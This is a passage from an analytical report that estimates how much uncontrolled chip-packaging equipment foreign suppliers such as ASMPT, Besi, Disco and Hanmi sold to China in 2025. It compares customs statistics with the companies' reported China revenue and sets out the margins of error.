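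The rest of the chart fits that explanation. Hong Kong has a single figure of $2.4 billion, which must be almost entirely re-exports, since Hong Kong makes very little chip equipment. The two figures are $7.5 billion and $6.8 billion for the Netherlands, $5.9 billion and $5.3 billion for the United States, and $2.0 billion and $0.7 billion for Malaysia. If the larger figure in each pair is China's, China recorded about $3.9 billion more in total than these three countries and the chart's remaining partners (including Taiwan, Germany, Israel and Austria) did. Singapore and Hong Kong together exported about $4.5 billion more than China attributes to them, so machines passing through the two ports could account for nearly all the discrepancies.

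That makes the total look more reliable than the figure for any one partner. On this reading, Malaysia's export records miss almost two-thirds of the Malaysian-made equipment in China. The share missed could be larger or smaller for packaging machines, because the chart covers all chip equipment and consists mostly of front-end tools.

### The American toolmakers' missing billions in 2025

The 2025 figures for the United States show most clearly the difference between a machine's origin and its maker's nationality. China imported about $2 billion of chip equipment directly from the United States, down more than 34% from the year before and the lowest since 2017, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*. Imports from Singapore rose more than 17% to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Three US toolmakers,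 Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, together had nearly $19 billion of revenue from China.

The customs figure for imports from the United States leaves out almost $17 billion of American companies' sales, or roughly nine-tenths. The main known cause is that these companies make tools in other countries. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that Lam is building large manufacturing capacity in Malaysia and that Applied Materials and KLA manufacture in Singapore. When an American company sells China a tool from one of these plants, China records it as an import from Malaysia or Singapore.

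Factories in Southeast Asia cannot explain the whole difference, however. Imports from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia total $11.1 billion. Even if the three American companies had sold all of these goods, about $8 billion of their revenue would remain unexplained. Other companies certainly sold some of them, since factories in Singapore and Malaysia also make packaging machines.

Several causes of the remaining difference are clear, though public figures do not show how much each contributes:

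- The periods differ. The fiscal years of Lam and KLA end in June, so their "2025" includes the second half of 2024, while the customs figures cover the calendar year.
- Revenue includes maintenance work, which never crosses a border as goods.
- KLA mostly sells inspection and measuring machines, many of which belong in Chapter 90. A count limited to heading 8486 would omit them.
- American toolmakers have plants in other places too, including Israel and Austria. Silverado's chart for 2023 has $0.7 billion for Austria and, depending on the side, $0.5 billion or $1.1 billion for Israel.
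- If a toolmaker imports a machine through its own Chinese subsidiary, the declared value may be an internal price below what the final customer pays.
- Each company also has its own rule for which sales count as Chinese.

Nikkei Asia also probably counted a narrower set of goods than the other analyses did. It describes the $5.7 billion from Singapore as a record, yet both of Silverado's figures for Singapore in 2023 are higher. Nikkei Asia also puts China's imports from Japan at more than $42 billion for the six years from 2020 to 2025. But Silverado reports $11.1 billion for 2023, and TrendForce reports $14.3 billion for 2024 and $6.4 billion for the first half of 2025. Those figures add up to nearly $32 billion, which would leave little more than $10 billion for the other three and a half years. That is hard to believe because, according to TrendForce's article, Japan supplied about 30%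 of China's chip equipment imports throughout the past four years.

Nikkei Asia may have left out spare parts or measuring instruments, and either omission would make the $8 billion remainder look larger than it is. Part of the Singaporean and Malaysian totals came from other companies, which makes the remainder look smaller. Without the companies' shipment records, outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

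The $8 billion has many ordinary causes, some of them probably large, and nothing here suggests that it is evidence of smuggling. But the case does show that comparing national totals with company revenue would reveal little about a few hundred million dollars of unusual sales, even if they had taken place.

### Machines from a company's plants abroad

The same problem affects packaging equipment made by Besi. The company has long assembled most of its die bonders, its main product, in Malaysia, though Nikkei Asia lists it, after ASML and ASM, among the companies that make the Netherlands an important source of China's chip equipment. When one of those bonders goes from Malaysia to a Chinese packaging contractor, China's customs service should record an import from Malaysia. Dutch export statistics include the machine only if it first passes through the Netherlands.

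Dutch figures are therefore a poor measure of Besi's sales, and for chip equipment as a whole they mainly reflect ASML's lithography machines. The Dutch total under 8486.40 would exclude the lithography machines, but it would also miss the bonders from Malaysia. Malaysian figures include the output of Besi's plant but combine it with that of Lam and other foreign companies, and only six-digit data separate bonders from etchers.

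Trade data do not include the moulding machines that Besi sells to Chinese customers from its Leshan plant. Imported components for these machines may appear under either 8486.90, where customs services such as Japan's record weight but not the number of units, or the codes for motors, electronics and other general goods.

ASMPT has also manufactured in southern China. If the bonders it sells to Chinese customers come from those plants, import data will understate its position in the market. If the plants mostly make other equipment or parts, the data from Singapore and Malaysia will be a better guide. The company's nationality does not establish where its bonders are made, which could differ between ordinary wire bonders and TC bonders for HBM.

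Chinese import figures leave out machines made in China, with one exception. When goods leave the country and come back, Chinese customs counts them as imports of Chinese origin. According to the method note in Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, these re-imports came to $244 million of chip equipment in 2023, or about 0.6% of the total. They could include machines that foreign companies build in China, but the sum is too small to make up for the omission.

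Factory moves can also create false trends. If a foreign supplier moved production of a packaging machine from Malaysia to China and kept the same customers, China's imports would fall even though its factories received as many machines as before. Someone looking only at customs data might conclude that new controls had worked, or that Chinese toolmakers had replaced the foreign company. The supplier's accounts would show unchanged sales.

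## What suppliers' China revenue measures

A supplier's China revenue is a useful check on customs data because it doesn't depend on where the supplier built a machine or what route it took to the buyer. But companies differ in which sales they count as Chinese, and the total can include other kinds of equipment. For Hanmi and Disco, the commonly used figures don't include a China total.

### The four companies' figures

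ASMPT and Besi both break down revenue by country in the notes to their accounts. ASMPT's *Annual Report 2025* gives two years of figures on a comparable basis, and the *Interim Report 2026* adds China's share for the first half of 2026. Besi gives two years of figures by country, and the share for Asia as a whole back to 2021.

Disco's total sales for the year to March 2026 come from its securities report, the annual filing that Japanese law requires. Its quarterly slides show only a combined figure for Asia, so a China figure would have to come from the securities report's note on sales by region. Hanmi's 2025 total comes from its February 2026 announcement, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Achieves Record-High Sales in 2025* (2026).

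In the table, a dash means that the figure is unverified, not that it is zero.

| Company | Period | Total revenue | China revenue | China share | What counts as a China sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi | 2024 | about 559bn won | — | — | — |
| Hanmi | 2025 | 576.7bn won | — | — | — |
| ASMPT | 2024 (restated) | HK$12.48bn | HK$5.07bn | 40.6% | Customer located in China |
| ASMPT | 2025 | HK$13.74bn | HK$5.67bn | 41.3% | Same |
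| ASMPT | First half of 2026 | HK$8.90bn | about HK$3.76bn | 42.2% | Presumably the same |
| Disco | Year to March 2022 | 253.8bn yen | — | — | — |
| Disco | Year to March 2023 | 284.1bn yen | — | — | — |
| Disco | Year to March 2024 | 307.6bn yen | — | — | — |
| Disco | Year to March 2025 | 393.3bn yen | — | — | — |
| Disco | Year to March 2026 | 436.9bn yen | — | — | — |
| Besi | 2021 | €749.3m | — | — (all Asia: 77.8%) | — |
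| Besi | 2022 | €722.9m | — | — (all Asia: 75.9%) | — |
| Besi | 2023 | €578.9m | — | — (all Asia: 73.1%) | — |
| Besi | 2024 | €607.5m | €204.3m | 33.6% | Customer billed in China |
| Besi | 2025 | €591.3m | €207.2m | 35.0% | Same |

In dollars, ASMPT's China revenue in 2025 was about $730 million and Besi's about $235 million.

China's share of a supplier's revenue also depends on sales elsewhere, so it is easy to misread without the revenue amounts. China made up 41% of ASMPT's revenue in both 2024 and 2025, even though ASMPT's China revenue grew 12%, because its total revenue also grew. Besi's China revenue rose only 1.4%, but China's share of its revenue rose by more than a percentage point, mostly because of weaker sales elsewhere.

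Annual figures also don't show changes within the year. China accounted for 38.1% of ASMPT's revenue in the first half of 2025, and the full-year figure implies about 44% in the second half. The share was 42.2% in the first half of 2026, higher than a year earlier but lower than in the previous six months. ASMPT's China revenue in that half rose nearly 60% from a year earlier, and the company attributes the higher share mainly to wire and die bonders.

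### Which sales count as Chinese

ASMPT sorts revenue by the location of its customers, and Besi by the country it bills. The two methods give the same result when a Chinese contractor buys a machine for its own plant, but they can differ when the buyer is a multinational. If a European chipmaker orders a die bonder for its plant in Wuxi and asks Besi to invoice its head office, Besi would presumably count the sale as European, although the machine goes to China. If Besi invoices the chipmaker's Chinese subsidiary instead, the sale counts as Chinese. ASMPT doesn't specify whether a customer's location means the factory, the subsidiary that signs the contract or the parent company.

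It is hard to tell how much revenue comes from machines billed to one country but shipped to another. Besi earns most of its revenue from shipments to factories in Asia, including those of European and North American chipmakers. It billed 76% of its 2025 revenue to Asian customers, so these chipmakers seem to pay for many of their machines through Asian subsidiaries. But Besi also billed €86 million to the United States and €45 million to various European countries, and some of those machines may have gone to plants in Asia, including China.

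Suppliers' China revenue includes machines billed to plants in China, whether the plants are Chinese-owned or foreign-owned. Besi's customer list includes the Chinese contractors JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, as well as Infineon and STMicroelectronics, European chipmakers with packaging plants in China. Neither Besi nor ASMPT breaks down its China revenue by who owns the plant.

A second geographical table in Besi's accounts sorts revenue by the Besi subsidiary that made the sale, and it places €583.6 million of the €591.3 million in Singapore. If Besi builds a bonder in Malaysia and sells it through Singapore to a Chinese contractor, Chinese customs records an import from Malaysia, while the first table lists the sale under China and the second lists it under Singapore. Commercial databases that list "revenue by country" often don't say which kind of table they used, so it is worth checking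 the filing.

### What the totals include besides packaging machines

This problem is largest for ASMPT, which reports China revenue only for the whole group. Of the group's HK$13.74 billion revenue in 2025, HK$6.36 billion came from surface-mount technology, machines that place finished components onto circuit boards. Most of these are not packaging machines, and they normally fall outside customs heading 8486.

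ASMPT's circuit-board business earned more worldwide than the whole group earned in China, so these totals alone can't show that any of the China revenue came from chip packaging. Some of it clearly did, since ASMPT describes strong demand from Chinese contractors for wire and die bonders. The chip-packaging part would be about HK$3.0 billion ($390 million) if China's share were the same in both businesses, but nothing in the accounts shows that it is. ASMPT reports that both businesses grew in China, and attributes the growth in circuit-board machines to electric cars and AI server boards.

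Excluding ASMPT's circuit-board business entirely would slightly understate its packaging-equipment revenue, because that business also sells machines for system-in-package products, which combine several chips and other components in one package. ASMPT counts these as advanced packaging.

ASMPT also decided to sell NEXX, an American maker of plating and deposition tools for advanced packaging, and removed it from both the 2025 figures and the restated 2024 ones. NEXX had revenue of HK$785 million in 2025, according to ASMPT's *Announcement Of 2025 Audited Results For The Year Ended 31 December 2025*. With NEXX included, ASMPT's China share that year would have been between 39% and 44%, depending on how much of NEXX's revenue came from China. The sale closed on 3 June 2026, so NEXX's later sales to China belong in its new owner's accounts. Comparing ASMPT's original 2023 figures with its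 restated 2024 figures would show a drop in sales that is partly due to NEXX's removal.

Besides machines, Disco's China revenue comes mainly from blades and grinding wheels. If these make up the same share of its sales in China as of its shipments worldwide, they account for more than a fifth of its China revenue. Sales of blades and wheels depend on how many Disco machines Chinese factories already own and how heavily they use them. These sales could grow even in a year when Disco delivered no new machines to China, and a factory that bought its grinder before October 2022 would still add to them by buying wheels.

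The other companies' revenue also includes spare parts and services. If these made up the same share of Besi's revenue in China as they did worldwide, 15%, they would come to about €31 million there in 2025. ASMPT includes installation, training and maintenance in its revenue. This revenue is relevant to controls because advanced machines need parts and service to keep running, but it shouldn't be included in an estimate of how many new machines China received.

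Adding up the four companies' China revenue would leave out most of the test segment, because none of them is a leading maker of testers. It would also leave out Applied Materials' stacking tools. Applied Materials' China revenue comes mostly from front-end equipment, so including all of it would make the total much less accurate.

All four companies also sell to makers of ordinary chips. Besi estimates that advanced packaging accounted for about 70% of its revenue in 2025, but its broad definition includes flip-chip bonding, a long-established method that joins a chip face down on its solder bumps. ASMPT's advanced packaging revenue was $532 million in 2025, 30% of the group total. Neither company gives a separate figure for China.

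ASMPT's China revenue is probably a poor guide to its sales there of TC bonders, the machines that matter most for HBM. Its revenue from TC bonders rose about 146% in 2025, while its sales to South Korea more than doubled and those to Taiwan rose by half. The company says TC bonders largely drove its growth in Asia outside China, and it attributes its growth in China to ordinary bonders and circuit-board machines. The China figure could still include a few TC bonders, since they would not change the total noticeably.

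### Currency, fiscal years and delay

The four companies report in four currencies, and exchange rates can create or hide growth. Disco's sales rose 72% in yen between the fiscal years ending in March 2022 and March 2026, but a little under 30% in dollars, because the yen fell from about 112 to the dollar to about 150. Dollar sales made up 72% of Besi's revenue in 2025, and the dollar weakened against the euro that year, so its China revenue rose 1.4% in euros but roughly 6% in dollars at average exchange rates. Revenue in any currency doesn't measure the number of machines sold, but a comparison with customs data in dollars should at least convert each year's revenue at that year's exchange rate.

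Disco's fiscal year ends in March, while the other three companies use the calendar year. A grinder that Disco sold in February 2025 counts toward its year ending March 2025, while a bonder that Besi sold the same day counts toward calendar 2025. Adding the two companies' annual figures therefore mixes sales made before and after the American rule of December 2024 took full effect. Quarterly figures would fix this for Disco's total sales but not for its China sales, because its slides report only Asia as a whole.

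The delay between order, shipment and recorded revenue is harder to correct for because it varies by machine. ASMPT records revenue from a standard machine on delivery, but from a new or highly customised one only when the customer accepts it. Disco also records revenue from its machines on acceptance. An ordinary wire bonder therefore appears in ASMPT's revenue almost as soon as it is delivered. Revenue from a new kind of TC bonder or hybrid bonder is more likely to be recorded only after acceptance, so the lag is probably longest for the most advanced tools.

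According to Besi, the machines that bring in most of its revenue take 4 to 12 weeks from order to delivery, while its most precise bonders, the hybrid bonder and a TC bonder called TC Next, take 6 to 9 months. If a Chinese company ordered one of these bonders in December 2025, the sale would not appear in Besi's China revenue until the middle of 2026 at the earliest.

Besi's orders were 64% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the first, and the company lists demand from Chinese contractors for AI applications among the main causes. In the fourth quarter it took €250 million of orders worldwide and recorded €166 million of revenue. The 1.4% rise in its China revenue for 2025 is therefore a poor measure of Chinese demand at the end of that year. Much of that demand will appear in 2026 revenue, unless customers cancelled their orders.

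ASMPT may also provide a real example of a factory move that distorts import data. In August 2025 it announced that it would close its equipment subsidiary in Shenzhen, China, and its plants in other countries may now supply the same Chinese customers.

### What is known about Hanmi's sales to China

Hanmi is the supplier whose China revenue would be most useful to know, because it leads in TC bonders for HBM. Commonly cited figures split its sales between South Korea and the rest of the world, and sometimes list Taiwan separately. If Hanmi publishes a China share, it would be in the notes to its Korean-language filings.

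The best-known figures on Hanmi Semiconductor's sales allow for 2025 China revenue of anywhere from zero to about 300 billion won. Komachine's *hanmi semiconductor*, a profile in a Korean machinery directory, puts exports at 80.7% of 2025 sales, or about 465 billion won. Chiang and Chen report in *Hanmi confident in securing all HBM4 equipment orders* that half of sales in the first six months of 2025 went to Taiwan. Sales in those months were about 327 billion won, so Taiwan accounted for roughly 164 billion. The remaining 300 billion won of exports could have gone to Taiwan in the second half of the year, or to Singapore, the United States, China or anywhere else.

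In a July preview of Hanmi's second-quarter results, stock analyst Cha Yong-ho (2025) forecast that sales to South Korea and China would fall to 10–20% of the total and that most of the rest would go to Taiwan, for a North American customer. It is unclear whether the 10–20% covers the two countries together or each of them. Either way, China would account for at most a fifth of the 177 billion won in sales that Cha expected, or about 35 billion won. This is an outsider's forecast for one quarter, not a reported figure.

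Under a location rule, Hanmi's "Taiwan" revenue mainly reflects purchases by the North American customer, presumably Micron, an American memory maker with large plants in Taiwan. Hanmi's China revenue could likewise include sales to the Chinese plants of Samsung or SK hynix.

A China total for Hanmi would also include machines other than TC bonders. Hanmi's total sales in the first three quarters of 2025 were about 494 billion won (roughly $350 million), and TechInsights' figure for its TC bonders for HBM is about 70% of that. Most of the remainder came from other machines, including one that cuts packaged chips apart, inspects them and sorts them. Ordinary Chinese contractors are natural customers for that machine, so China's share of Hanmi's TC bonder sales could be well below its share of Hanmi's total sales.

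Hanmi's sales also vary sharply from one quarter to the next. They fell by half in the fourth quarter of 2025, to 83.0 billion won, according to Digital Today (2026). China's share of its sales in a single quarter could double or halve because one Korean or American customer moved a delivery date.

### Counting bonders from contract notices

South Korea requires listed companies to announce large supply contracts. Unlike regional revenue figures, these notices show individual orders, normally stating the buyer and the contract's value. Dividing that value by a typical machine price gives an approximate number of machines.

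At about 3 billion won for each TC bonder, a Hanmi order for 44.2 billion won was probably for 14 or 15 machines, which would imply a price of 3.16 billion or 2.95 billion won each. The number could be lower if the contract also covered spare parts or installation, and would be higher if Hanmi gave a large customer a discount.

A price of 3 billion won, a little over $2 million, is plausible. Besi says its most precise bonders sell for €2 million to €3.5 million, compared with an average of more than €400,000 for much of the rest of its product range. At 3 billion won each, Hanmi's sales of TC bonders for HBM in the first three quarters of 2025 would come to fewer than 120 machines. An order for 14 or 15 machines is a substantial part of a year's supply, and its value is more than half of Hanmi's total revenue in the fourth quarter.

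The method fails for smaller orders. Companies on the Korea Exchange's main market must normally announce a contract if it is worth at least 5% of the previous year's sales, or 2.5% for the largest companies. For Hanmi in 2026, 5% is about 28.8 billion won. A Chinese memory maker could order nine bonders at 3 billion won each without triggering a notice, and could do so again later if the exchange treated the two orders as separate contracts. Hanmi can announce smaller orders voluntarily, but it has more reason to publicise one from SK hynix than one from CXMT. Companies can also ask to keep some contract details confidential.

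So the absence of a notice naming a Chinese buyer is weak evidence that there were no sales. It makes a single very large order less likely, but it doesn't rule out a series of small ones.

ASMPT and Besi reveal even less about individual buyers. They report a customer's purchases separately only if it provides more than 10% of revenue. ASMPT had no such customer in 2024 or 2025. Besi had one in 2024, at 14.7% of revenue, and none in 2025. A single Chinese buyer could therefore have spent up to €59 million with Besi in 2025 without being reported separately. That would buy 16 of Besi's most precise bonders at the top of their price range, or 29 at the bottom.

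ASMPT sometimes announces the number of machines in an order. In July 2026 it received orders for more than 50 TC bonders that join processors to substrates, from contractors that it describes as partners of a leading maker of advanced processors. It did not disclose the price or location. TC bonders are thus used for processors as well as HBM. ASMPT estimates that the whole market for TC bonders, including those for processors, was about $760 million in 2025, well above what TechInsights' figures imply for HBM alone.

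### The rumour that Hanmi would stop selling to China

In May 2025 a rumour spread that Hanmi would stop selling its bonders to China. Korean suppliers generally needed no licence for these sales, so a voluntary halt could have closed much of the possible gap without any change in the rules.

Hanmi's published sales totals don't show whether a halt took place. Its revenue reached a record in 2025, but sales to Taiwan and elsewhere could have offset the loss of Chinese customers. Cha still included China in the forecast for the second quarter, two months after the rumour. This is only slight evidence against a halt, because machines ordered before May could have arrived in June, and Cha did not separate China from South Korea.

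In March 2026 Hanmi displayed new bonders in Shanghai, which makes a complete and lasting withdrawal from the Chinese market unlikely. But the display is not evidence of a sale. Foreign chipmakers with plants in China also visit trade shows there, and Hanmi could have been willing to sell ordinary bonders to Chinese contractors while refusing to sell HBM bonders to Chinese memory makers.

A rumour about "bonders" and "China" doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. A refusal to sell to CXMT alone would be important for HBM but would barely affect Hanmi's revenue. A broader halt might show up in Korean exports to China on the customs line for die attach machines and wire bonders after a few months, once Hanmi had delivered its existing orders. Hanmi could still earn revenue in China from spare parts and servicing for the bonders already there.

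## How to estimate the uncontrolled flow, with its margin of error

No supplier publishes its sales of uncontrolled machines to China, but the accounts allow a rough estimate. For each supplier, start with its China revenue, keep the part that came from new packaging machines, then keep the part that needed no export licence. As a formula:

uncontrolled flow = the sum, over all suppliers, of (China revenue × share from new back-end machines × share uncontrolled on the date of sale)

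ASMPT, Besi and Disco publish the first factor. They don't publish the second for China, but their worldwide figures put limits on it. The third is a guess based on the rules, because suppliers don't report which of their sales needed a licence.

The same formula gives a second, smaller flow if the middle factor counts only tools for advanced packaging. This smaller flow matters more for AI chips but is much harder to estimate. A total made up mostly of wire bonders and dicing saws is little help in estimating it.

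### ASMPT in 2025

ASMPT earned HK$5.67 billion in China, less than either of its two businesses earned worldwide (HK$7.38 billion for chip packaging and HK$6.36 billion for circuit-board machines). Based on these totals alone, its China sales of packaging equipment could be anywhere from zero to HK$5.67 billion. If China's share was the same in both businesses, they were about HK$3.0 billion, or $390 million.

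Other statements in the same results narrow the range. ASMPT had HK$3.35 billion of revenue in Europe and the Americas, and it attributes the decline in both regions largely to weak demand for circuit-board machines, so these presumably make up much of what it sells there. If they made up at least half, no more than HK$4.7 billion of circuit-board revenue came from the rest of the world. Even if all of that came from China, at least HK$1.0 billion of ASMPT's revenue in China must have come from chip packaging.

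The upper limit is less certain. Carmakers and their suppliers provided almost 16% of ASMPT's group revenue, about HK$2.2 billion, mainly because of electric cars in China. If half of that came from circuit-board machines sold in China, ASMPT's sales of chip-packaging equipment there were at most HK$4.6 billion. But ASMPT also sells packaging machines for car chips, so the limit may be higher.

These assumptions give a range of HK$1.0 billion to HK$4.6 billion, including spare parts and services. ASMPT doesn't say how much those contribute. Subtracting 15%, their share of Besi's worldwide sales, leaves about US$110 million to US$500 million of new machines. The estimate is US$330 million if China's share is the same in both businesses.

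ASMPT doesn't split its $532 million of advanced-packaging revenue by country, but its growth rates indicate how the China portion changed. Its total revenue in China grew by 12%, while its mainstream business there, which is everything except advanced packaging, grew by around 18%. Advanced-packaging revenue in China must therefore have grown by less than 12%, and may have shrunk, while it grew 30% worldwide.

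The growth rates also set an upper limit on advanced-packaging revenue from China. Worldwide advanced-packaging revenue was about $409 million in 2024, so China's part could not have exceeded that, and growth of less than 12% would keep it under $460 million in 2025. The results don't rule out a figure close to zero. Applying China's 41% share of group revenue would give $220 million, which is probably too high because growth was slower in China.

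### Besi and Disco

The range for Besi is much narrower because it sells little besides packaging equipment. It billed €207 million to China in 2025, and its spares and services brought in about €89 million worldwide. Its machine sales to China were therefore between €118 million, if Chinese customers bought all the spares and services, and €207 million, if they bought none. If spares and services made up the same share of sales in China as worldwide, machine sales were €176 million, or about $200 million. Besi's plating division also sells equipment for solar cells, but the whole division earned only €18 million, so this has little effect on the estimate.

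Besi's estimate that about 70% of its revenue came from advanced packaging also implies a minimum for such sales to China. The other 30% of revenue was about €177 million. Even if all of that came from China, at least €30 million of Besi's €207 million in sales there must have been for advanced packaging.

That minimum depends on Besi's broad definition of advanced packaging. Besi also estimates that 60% of its revenue came from applications that need chips placed to within 7 microns. By that stricter standard the minimum is zero, because the remaining 40%, about €237 million, is more than Besi's entire China revenue.

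Disco's annual securities report, which sorts sales by the customer's location, provides the missing China total. China accounted for ¥135.0 billion of ¥436.9 billion in the year to March 2026, or 31%, and ¥125.4 billion of ¥393.3 billion the year before. Adding a quarter of the earlier China figure to three-quarters of the later one gives roughly ¥133 billion for calendar 2025, or about $880 million at 150 yen to the dollar. This assumes sales were even through each year, so the estimate could be off by several billion yen.

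Machines made up 63% of Disco's worldwide sales in the year to March 2026. Blades and wheels brought in ¥95.0 billion, and other revenue, presumably mostly servicing, brought in ¥68.0 billion. Those two categories together exceed Disco's China sales, so the accounts alone don't prove that Disco sold any machines there. But if it sold none, China, which accounted for 31% of total sales, must have bought 83% of the blades, wheels and services.

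A more reasonable assumption is that China bought between a sixth and a half of them. Disco's machine sales to China in 2025 would then be between $360 million and $710 million, or $560 million if China's mix of purchases matched the worldwide mix. A few percent of those sales may have gone to makers of blank wafers, who don't use the machines for packaging.

Disco gives no separate figure for advanced packaging in China. Its regional sales suggest that most of its growth from AI came through Taiwan, where sales rose 58%, compared with 8% in China. TSMC and its affiliates bought ¥48.2 billion of Disco's products. But regional totals are only a loose guide to AI demand. Sales to South Korea, home to the two largest HBM makers, fell 22% even though Disco reported high demand for HBM that year.

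Hanmi's China revenue, anywhere from zero to about 300 billion won ($210 million), is too uncertain for the same treatment.

### The combined range

The table adds up the three companies' figures for 2025, in millions of dollars. The "same mix" column assumes that each company's China revenue had the same mix of products as its worldwide revenue.

| Supplier | China revenue | Machines: limits from the accounts alone | Machines: range with the assumptions above | Machines: same mix |
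|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASMPT | 730 | 0–730 | 110–500 | 330 |
| Besi | 235 | 135–235 | 135–235 | 200 |
| Disco | 880 | 0–880 | 360–710 | 560 |
| Total | 1,845 | 135–1,845 | 605–1,445 | 1,090 |

The last step is to estimate the share that was uncontrolled. Most sales of bonders, grinders and dicing saws in 2025 probably needed no licence, though this is less certain for ASMPT's sales from Singapore than for Disco's from Japan.

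Besi reports that trade restrictions did not hurt its revenue or orders in 2024 or 2025. That fits a high uncontrolled share but doesn't prove one, because licensed sales also count towards revenue.

A share of 80% to 100% seems reasonable for the three companies together. That gives an uncontrolled flow of roughly $0.5 billion to $1.4 billion, with a central guess of about $1.0 billion. Including Hanmi could raise the top of the range by up to $0.2 billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the product mix, so a more precise reading of the export rules would barely narrow the range.

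For advanced packaging, ASMPT and Besi's combined China revenue is estimated at between about $35 million and $700 million, including some parts and services. The uncontrolled share is also less certain here, because the Entity List includes some of the Chinese firms most involved in AI chips, though not CXMT as of late 2025.

### Missing suppliers, double counting and currency

The total for three companies leaves out a lot of equipment. Tokyo Seimitsu, a Japanese company that competes with Disco in dicing saws and grinders, had sales of ¥166.8 billion in the year to March 2026, according to its securities report. If China's share of those sales were the same as its share of Disco's, Tokyo Seimitsu's sales to China would be about $340 million, although part of that would come from wafer probers and measuring instruments.

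The estimate also excludes Kulicke & Soffa's wire bonders, most test equipment, other makers' TC bonders and NEXX's plating tools, so it is probably well below the total for all foreign suppliers.

Double counting is a smaller risk if the estimate uses each group's sales to outside customers. Besi's subsidiaries sell to one another before selling to customers, so their revenues add up to €1.31 billion, more than twice the €591 million that customers paid. Disco's Chinese sales subsidiary reports ¥126.0 billion in revenue, which overlaps with the group's China figure, so adding the two would count some sales twice.

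Currency conversion matters least. The Hong Kong dollar is pegged to the US dollar, so ASMPT's figures convert almost exactly. The yen is less stable, and Disco used a rate of 157 yen to the dollar in its forecast for April to June 2026. Applying that rate to 2025 by mistake would lower the estimate of Disco's China revenue by about $40 million, which is small compared with the $350 million range for its machines.

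### Published estimates

A better figure for China's purchases of packaging equipment exists, but only subscribers can see it. TechInsights' *Quarterly Assembly Packaging Equipment Regional Sales* (2025) describes reports that divide sales of this equipment among seven regions, including China, and give regional sales for particular companies. Those reports could replace most of the guesswork about product mix, but they would not show which sales were uncontrolled.

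CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, publishes market shares based on another TechInsights database. Companies report their revenue to TechInsights, which supplements it with public information and modelling. The database doesn't record where each sale took place, and CSET warns against using it to study regional markets.

CSET found that Chinese toolmakers earned 7% of worldwide sales of advanced-packaging tools in 2024. This figure doesn't measure how much Chinese buyers imported. CSET defines advanced-packaging tools as front-end-type machines adapted for packaging, such as etchers and deposition tools, and counts TC bonders and hybrid bonders separately, as bonding tools.

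SEMI's free regional figures don't separate packaging equipment from other chipmaking equipment. JCR, a Japanese credit-rating agency, uses SEMI's data in *半導体製造装置メーカー各社の 26/3 期決算の注目点* (2026) to report that China's spending was roughly flat in 2025 while Taiwan's rose 90%. Those totals are mostly for front-end machines, so they could hide a rise in spending on packaging equipment. Revenue from China grew in 2025 at both ASMPT and Besi.

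Yole's public figures and the other firms' totals allow a rough check on the estimate. China accounted for about 36% of world spending on all chipmaking equipment in 2025, and Yole's figures imply that foreign suppliers met 86% of its demand for packaging equipment. If China also accounted for 36% of spending on packaging equipment, foreign sales to China would be about $1.6 billion using TechInsights' figure for the world market, $1.9 billion using SEMI's and $2.2 billion using Yole's.

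These results look plausible compared with about $1.1 billion for three suppliers. The 36% is only an assumption, but it is roughly in line with China's share of revenue at ASMPT (41%), Besi (35%) and Disco (31%). The two bonder makers, Besi and ASMPT, also disagree about the market. Besi describes a long downturn among Chinese packaging contractors caused by overcapacity, with a recovery late in 2025, while ASMPT reports that the contractors' factories were busy.

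None of the four organisations appears to publish an estimate of uncontrolled tools. They categorise machines by function, but such an estimate would also need the model, buyer and date of each sale.

### Why a match with customs data would prove little

If China's 2025 imports under code 8486.40, which covers bonders, came to $1.1 billion, the close match with the same-mix total in the table would be coincidental and would not be strong support for the estimate.

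About half of the $1.1 billion in the table comes from Disco's saws and grinders, which mostly belong under a different code. So about half of the imports would have to be something else, such as other companies' wire bonders, tools for making masks, or wafer-handling systems.

Some of ASMPT's and Besi's machines would not appear in the import data. ASMPT had about 4,000 of its 9,000 employees in mainland China at the end of 2025, along with more than a third of its property, equipment and similar assets. Many of the machines it sells to Chinese customers may well be built there.

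The two sources also share some errors. A supplier's invoice can determine both the revenue in its accounts and the value on the customs declaration, so a match doesn't show that either record has the right product or final user.

A large mismatch would be more informative. Under the assumptions above, ASMPT and Besi together sold at least $245 million of machines in China. If total imports under the code are well below that, either those assumptions are wrong or the companies build more of their machines in China than outsiders realise.

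### Was the amount large?

The second premise in the argument for a harmful gap is that the uncontrolled flow was large. The evidence supports this reasonably well for packaging machines of all kinds. Three suppliers probably sold China about $1 billion of uncontrolled machines in 2025, and the whole foreign industry may have sold around twice as much. The industry total would be a substantial part of a world market of $5 billion to $7 billion, but only about 4% of what China spent on chipmaking equipment.

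The premise remains unproven for advanced packaging. The range of $35 million to $700 million is too wide to tell whether the flow is large or small, and even the lower figure depends on counting flip-chip bonding as advanced.

The estimate is also too coarse to detect a small but important sale. Three dozen TC bonders would cost about $75 million, but the range for ASMPT alone is $390 million wide. A low total would therefore be poor evidence that China did not get the machines it needed for HBM.

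### Which disclosures would help most

The combined range for machines would narrow the most if ASMPT reported China revenue separately for its two businesses. That would remove most of the $390 million that ASMPT contributes to the $840 million range. Disco could remove up to $350 million by reporting machines and consumables separately for each region, and Besi could remove about $100 million by doing the same. All three companies presumably have these figures already.

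For advanced packaging, the most useful number would be ASMPT's revenue from it in China, which could now be anything up to $460 million, and the next most useful would be Besi's. Suppliers could also report, without naming any customer, what share of their China sales needed a licence. That share would replace the guess in the formula's last factor.

For HBM, Hanmi's sales of TC bonders to China matter more than any of these, even though they would change the dollar total the least. Machine counts would be more useful than revenue, especially if Hanmi reported sales to Chinese-owned plants separately from sales to Samsung and SK hynix plants.

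## Who used the machines, and for what

The third premise in the argument that a harmful gap exists is that the uncontrolled machines went to producers of AI memory or AI packages. Testing this premise requires knowing what each machine can do and who bought it, but public sources rarely give both for the same sale.

### How far each machine narrows the use

End use is hardest to infer for wire bonders. Packagers use them for car chips, phone chips, ordinary memory and many other products, but not to connect the layers of an HBM stack.

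Sales of standard flip-chip bonders are only slightly more informative about end use. These machines place 3,000 to 10,000 chips an hour (Patel 2022, *Advanced Packaging Part 3*), and the chips can be for phones or servers. AMD used flip-chip bonding for its Fiji graphics processors, which sat beside HBM on an interposer, though many of them failed. A Chinese contractor could therefore package some AI processors without owning a TC bonder.

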